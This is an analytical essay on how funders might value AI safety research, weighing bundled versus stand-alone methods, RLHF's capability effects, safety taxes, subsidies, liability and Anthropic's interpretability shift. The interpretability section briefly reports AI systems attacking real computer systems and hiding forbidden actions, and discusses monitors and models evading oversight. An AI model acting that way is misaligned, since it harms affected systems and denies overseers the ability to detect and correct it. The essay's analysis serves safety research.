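E is the hardest term to estimate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79% score safety as pass or fail and ignore how severe each failure is. Suppose one model insults the user in 10 tests out of 1,000, and another helps design a weapon in 1. The second model ranks as safer on pass rate. Mistakes like this can reverse a funder's choice. If the stand-alone method's true effect is 2 instead of 5, making it cheaper is worth only 0.8.

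Making a method cheaper also won't help unless cost is what stops developers from using it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that developers don't necessarily choose safety measures by how much safety each provides for its cost, though this is commonly assumed. OpenAI's text watermark needed little computing, but the company feared losing customers, and research that halved the computing cost would not have addressed that fear.

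The rule treats every developer as equally important, which is reasonable for some dangers but not others. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe unless it adopts the method. Each adopter then cuts the total risk by about one percentage point. If the chance is 50% each, the first five adopters together cut the total risk only from 99.9% to 96.9%, while the last one cuts it from 50% to zero. When the risk from each developer is this high, a funder should favor methods that every developer will use, either because they are profitable or because the law requires them.

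### Methods that competition would spread

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, makes the strongest case for bundled methods. In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, it describes the ideal technique as one that removes the risk of catastrophe and improves capability so clearly that anyone trying to build AGI has to use it. Its candidates include building models that automatically consider how their decisions affect others, and rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer.

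AE Studio surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. This shows that many researchers find such work acceptable, but not that they would fund it ahead of other work.

In *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, AE Studio adds the example of Georgetown, Texas, a traditionally conservative city that switched to renewable electricity in 2015 because wind and solar offered lower and more stable costs. AE Studio wants governments to support alignment as they supported solar power, for instance by giving computing credits to companies that use the best methods. It also wants more money for neglected ideas, and accepts that most will fail.

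The proposal is more persuasive because it emphasizes neglected ideas, which developers are less likely to discover without help. AE Studio's main example, training on human feedback, is weaker. Nearly every leading developer adopted it, but we can't tell from that how many would have done so if safety researchers had never worked on it.

AE Studio acknowledges that methods like its examples are very unlikely to be enough for AI far more capable than people, and that greater capability can give models new ways around human oversight. One commenter objected that its plan would make sense if the arrival date of powerful AI were fixed, but that such research can bring the date forward. In the valuation rule, these concerns lower E and raise H.

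### Work that developers won't do anyway

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives nearly the opposite advice. It suggests that safety researchers avoid *capabilities externalities*, which are increases in general capability that result from safety research. Greater capability can increase some risks while reducing others. Companies already pay for plenty of capability research, so a safety funder adds little by paying for more.

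They recommend problems that are important, neglected and tractable. They think a problem is more likely to be neglected if it concerns rare catastrophes, the distant future or harm spread thinly across many people. Developers also gain least from solving these problems, so this advice leads mostly to stand-alone methods.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both safety tests and ordinary capability tests. Their example is *anomaly detection*, in which a model recognizes that an input is unlike anything it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so a researcher who only improves accuracy hasn't added any safety beyond what greater accuracy brings by default. Other methods improve detection without much effect on accuracy.

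Some researchers reply that they need more capable models to study the dangers of future ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that other people will build those models, and safety researchers can use them afterwards.

Ren and colleagues similarly advise working on problems that larger models won't solve. They also give funders a reason to be suspicious of work labeled as safety research. Researchers can describe capability work this way to win grants, and people tend to accept the description without question when a well-known safety researcher does the work.

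Funders could ask applicants to compare safety methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. In research on whether image classifiers can handle blurred or distorted pictures, early measures adjusted for capability, but later studies dropped the adjustment. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks where a developer can't raise its score just by training a larger model.

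This approach keeps both H and A₀ low, but it can leave A₁ low too, because developers have less reason to adopt a method with no capability gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly address this by recommending research that makes safety features cheaper, so that future developers include more of them. But a funder who avoided every capability externality would reject the bundled method with 20% counterfactual adoption, which prevents 1.4 units of harm and causes 0.1. Hendrycks and Mazeika's alternative, improving the balance between safety and capability, would allow that method.

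### The dispute over human feedback

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work from 2017 to 2020 on human-feedback training, which he helped develop at OpenAI. He argued that researchers have to implement basic solutions before they can test harder ones. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same components as human-feedback training. If he is right, E for this research should include part of the benefit of later methods, as well as the safety of models trained on human feedback.

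Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he worked there and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought developers could have trained nearly as good a product by having models imitate good answers.

A critic in the discussion of Christiano's post thought the harm was far greater. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

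Christiano and the critic disagreed less than they first appeared to. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that figure for ChatGPT as a whole, and guessed that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would do three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success depended on human feedback. The critic later cited an early Microsoft chatbot as proof that a product trained without human feedback would fail commercially, but relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

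Another commenter argued that the research couldn't have been beneficial, because it made no difference if others would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit.

The valuation rule can account for timing. Suppose E is 2 over ten years, or 0.2 a year. Research that leads 80% of developers to adopt the method a year sooner than they otherwise would have is worth 0.16 (80% of 0.2) before subtracting H.

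A funder has to make the same assumption about timing when counting a method's harm as when counting its safety benefit. It can't claim credit for the safety benefit because nobody else would have developed the method, then dismiss the harm because somebody soon would have. The first critic complained that defenders of human-feedback research had done roughly this. If rivals were a year behind, the research brought both the safety benefit and the added capability forward by a year.

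### When a research subsidy can stop

AE Studio's comparison with solar power relies on the idea that support can be temporary. Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modeled when temporary support works. In their model, an economy can use clean or dirty inputs, and researchers choose which kind to improve. When the two are close substitutes, researchers earn more by improving whichever is already ahead, so if dirty technology has a head start, the market widens the gap.

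For example, suppose dirty energy costs 10 and clean energy costs 15, and researchers cut the cost of whichever one they work on by 10% a year. Without a subsidy, they all work on dirty energy. If a subsidy moves them to clean energy, its cost falls below 10 after four years. Buyers then switch, and researchers have reason to keep improving clean energy without the subsidy, so the government can end it. If the government waits five years to start the subsidy, dirty energy will cost only 5.9 by then, and the subsidy will have to last nine years.

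This depends on buyers being willing to replace one input with the other. If they are less willing, the use of dirty inputs can keep growing with the economy even after researchers have switched to clean technology, so the government has to intervene permanently. Acemoglu and colleagues also recommend combining research subsidies with a carbon tax, since subsidies alone do little to reduce pollution in the meantime.

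Customers would probably treat a safe chatbot and a less safe one as close substitutes if both did the same job. But the comparison with energy fails in another way, because most AI safety methods are added to a model rather than replacing it. Researchers can bring the cost of a screening classifier close to zero, but a model with the classifier will never be cheaper to run than the same model without it. Even if the classifier adds only 1% to the cost, a developer that cares only about money will switch it off.

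Safe and unsafe AI also share most of their technology, so better chips and pretraining make both cheaper. If a safe system costs 50% more than an unsafe one and both costs fall by 10% a year, the safe system will still cost 50% more after ten years.

Temporary subsidies could work for a design whose safety developers can't remove without losing performance. AI models that have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems came close to this. But developers are now making models that reason well without writing, which is like improving the dirty technology while the clean one falls behind. If an alternative with readable reasoning could compete at all, the economic model suggests funding it early. But it's hard to name a current design likely to overtake its less safe rivals once the funding stops.

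### Costs that remain and costs that peak

Researchers can't turn every safety measure into a bundled one. Some testing before release saves a developer money because it finds faults that customers would complain about. Suppose the first 100 hours of testing pay for themselves in this way. The next 100 may still find dangerous behavior, but they delay the product for faults that customers would never notice. A developer acting only in its own interest would stop after the first 100 hours, so it needs another reason to continue. The same applies to human approval of an AI agent's actions. A company will want a person to approve large payments, but checking every action would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

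Developers can reduce such costs by using expensive measures only on the most dangerous tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving costly, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If the safe agent costs five times as much and handles 1% of tasks, total costs rise by 4%. This makes expensive stand-alone methods more attractive to research than their price suggests. But the developer has to recognize the dangerous tasks in advance, and an attacker can split a dangerous task into steps that look harmless.

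The cost of safety may also change as AI becomes more powerful. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines the safety tax as the total investment that safety requires divided by total investment in capability. Suppose a technology needs $10 million of safety work when developers have spent $1 billion on capability, $50 billion when they have spent $100 billion, and $100 billion when they have spent $1 trillion. The tax rises from 1% to 50%, then falls to 10%.

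Cotton-Barratt thinks developers' ability to coordinate to bear the tax depends most on how high it peaks, then on how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts. He also considers the tax's long-term level, because competition has more time to weaken a permanent commitment. Some problems have lasting solutions, as when error-correcting codes largely solved signal noise, while others resemble computer security, where new systems keep creating new weaknesses.

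He expects the tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately more capable than people. By then, AI might do much of the research, and capability research may be easier to automate than safety research because its results are easier to measure. A funder should therefore ask whether a method will still work at that point. Human feedback may improve chatbots today, but it is less useful when people can't tell which of two answers is better.

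A sudden jump in capability might also require developers to put almost all additional effort into safety for a while. Anthropic recently made a similar tradeoff. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on November 30. The pause is a stand-alone measure with a large time-to-deployment tax, so it's evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept one. But the pause may not slow development inside the company, and competitors may not follow.

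### Rules, liability and government purchasing

A performance gain is only one reason developers adopt a safety method. Governments can also influence that decision in several ways, each of which depends on research.

| Approach | Effect on the developer | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling | Improves the product | A gain the developer can't keep without the safety |
| Legal requirement | Adds a penalty for not adopting | A usable method, or a way to measure the harm |
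| Liability | Makes the developer pay for harm | A victim who can prove what caused it |
| Tax credit for research | Makes safety research cheaper | A way to tell safety work from capability work |
| Government purchasing | Brings extra sales | A standard that companies can meet |

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for rewards because strict AI regulation currently has little political support in the United States. He models a research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for working on rare diseases. The companies already had money, but the credit changed where they spent it. Arbel thinks AI companies need the same encouragement. He writes that OpenAI publicly committed 20% of its computing to its safety team but left the team with only 1–2%.

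Arbel also proposes a tax credit for customers who buy certified AI services. If a certified service costs $105 and its uncertified rival costs $100, a 10% credit lowers the certified price to $94.50. The credit gives the safe product a price advantage that researchers couldn't, and foreign developers would have to meet the same standard to benefit. Priority in government contracts would work similarly for companies that want to sell to the government.

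Arbel doubts that companies would go to much trouble to misuse research credits, because they already have every reason to invest in capability. This seems too optimistic, since a company could claim the credit without moving any money, by describing work it was already doing as safety research. Arbel and his coauthor propose independent checks, which would have to be good enough to distinguish relabeled work from actual safety research.

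Liability lets a government encourage safety without choosing the method. A developer that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. But a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. Liability is therefore better suited to harms a company can pay for, such as those from a chatbot's bad legal advice, than to catastrophes.

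Legislators and courts find it easier to demand a precaution that already exists. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. In a negligence case, an established practice helps a court decide what reasonable care involves. Arbel writes that AI doesn't yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, so legislators would have trouble specifying what developers must do.

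A stand-alone method is worth more than its voluntary adoption suggests if a law might later require it. The new method in the table is worth 0.5 when 10% of developers use it. If there is also a 20% chance that a law will later require everyone to use it, the expected value rises by 5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.9, to 1.4, slightly more than the value of the bundled method with low counterfactual adoption. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar argument about crises, when governments act quickly and tend to use whatever ideas are available.

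The Clean Air Act of 1970 is an exception, since its limits forced carmakers to develop technology that didn't yet exist. Regulators could set those limits because they could measure exhaust emissions, but they have no equivalent measure for the most serious AI risks. Research on measurement might therefore be worth funding even if it improves no product and protects nobody directly, because it would allow governments to set limits and let developers work out how to meet them.

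Making a method cheaper also helps after a law requires it. Few companies would risk a fine to avoid a cost of 0.1%, but many would look for a way around a cost of 80%. Some companies will cheat, as Volkswagen did, so inspectors also need a way to check that a developer uses the method outside the official test.

### Anthropic's change of direction in interpretability

Anthropic recently made a choice of this kind about *interpretability*, research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier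 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey gives several reasons. Anthropic's newest models are much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult, but Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

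These tools partly bundle safety with performance, since finding the cause of unwanted behavior also helps a company fix its product. Monitoring for rare, dangerous behavior is closer to a stand-alone safety method. Anthropic has chosen work with a smaller possible benefit but a much better chance of being used soon.

Suppose a complete explanation of neural networks would have an effect of 10, but the research has only a 5% chance of success, after which 60% of developers would use it. The research then has an expected value of 0.3. Monitoring tools with an effect of 1 that 70% of developers would use, and that nobody would otherwise build, are worth 0.7. If the research had a 15% chance of success, it would be worth 0.9, more than the tools. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to be sure which option is worth more.

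An outside funder could reasonably make the opposite choice from Anthropic and support long-term interpretability research over monitoring tools. Anthropic needs monitoring tools for its own models and will pay for them. If 60% of developers would have such tools without the funder's help and 70% would have them with it, the funder's contribution is only the 10-point difference. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from the long-term research, so each additional researcher there is less likely to duplicate work that others would have done.
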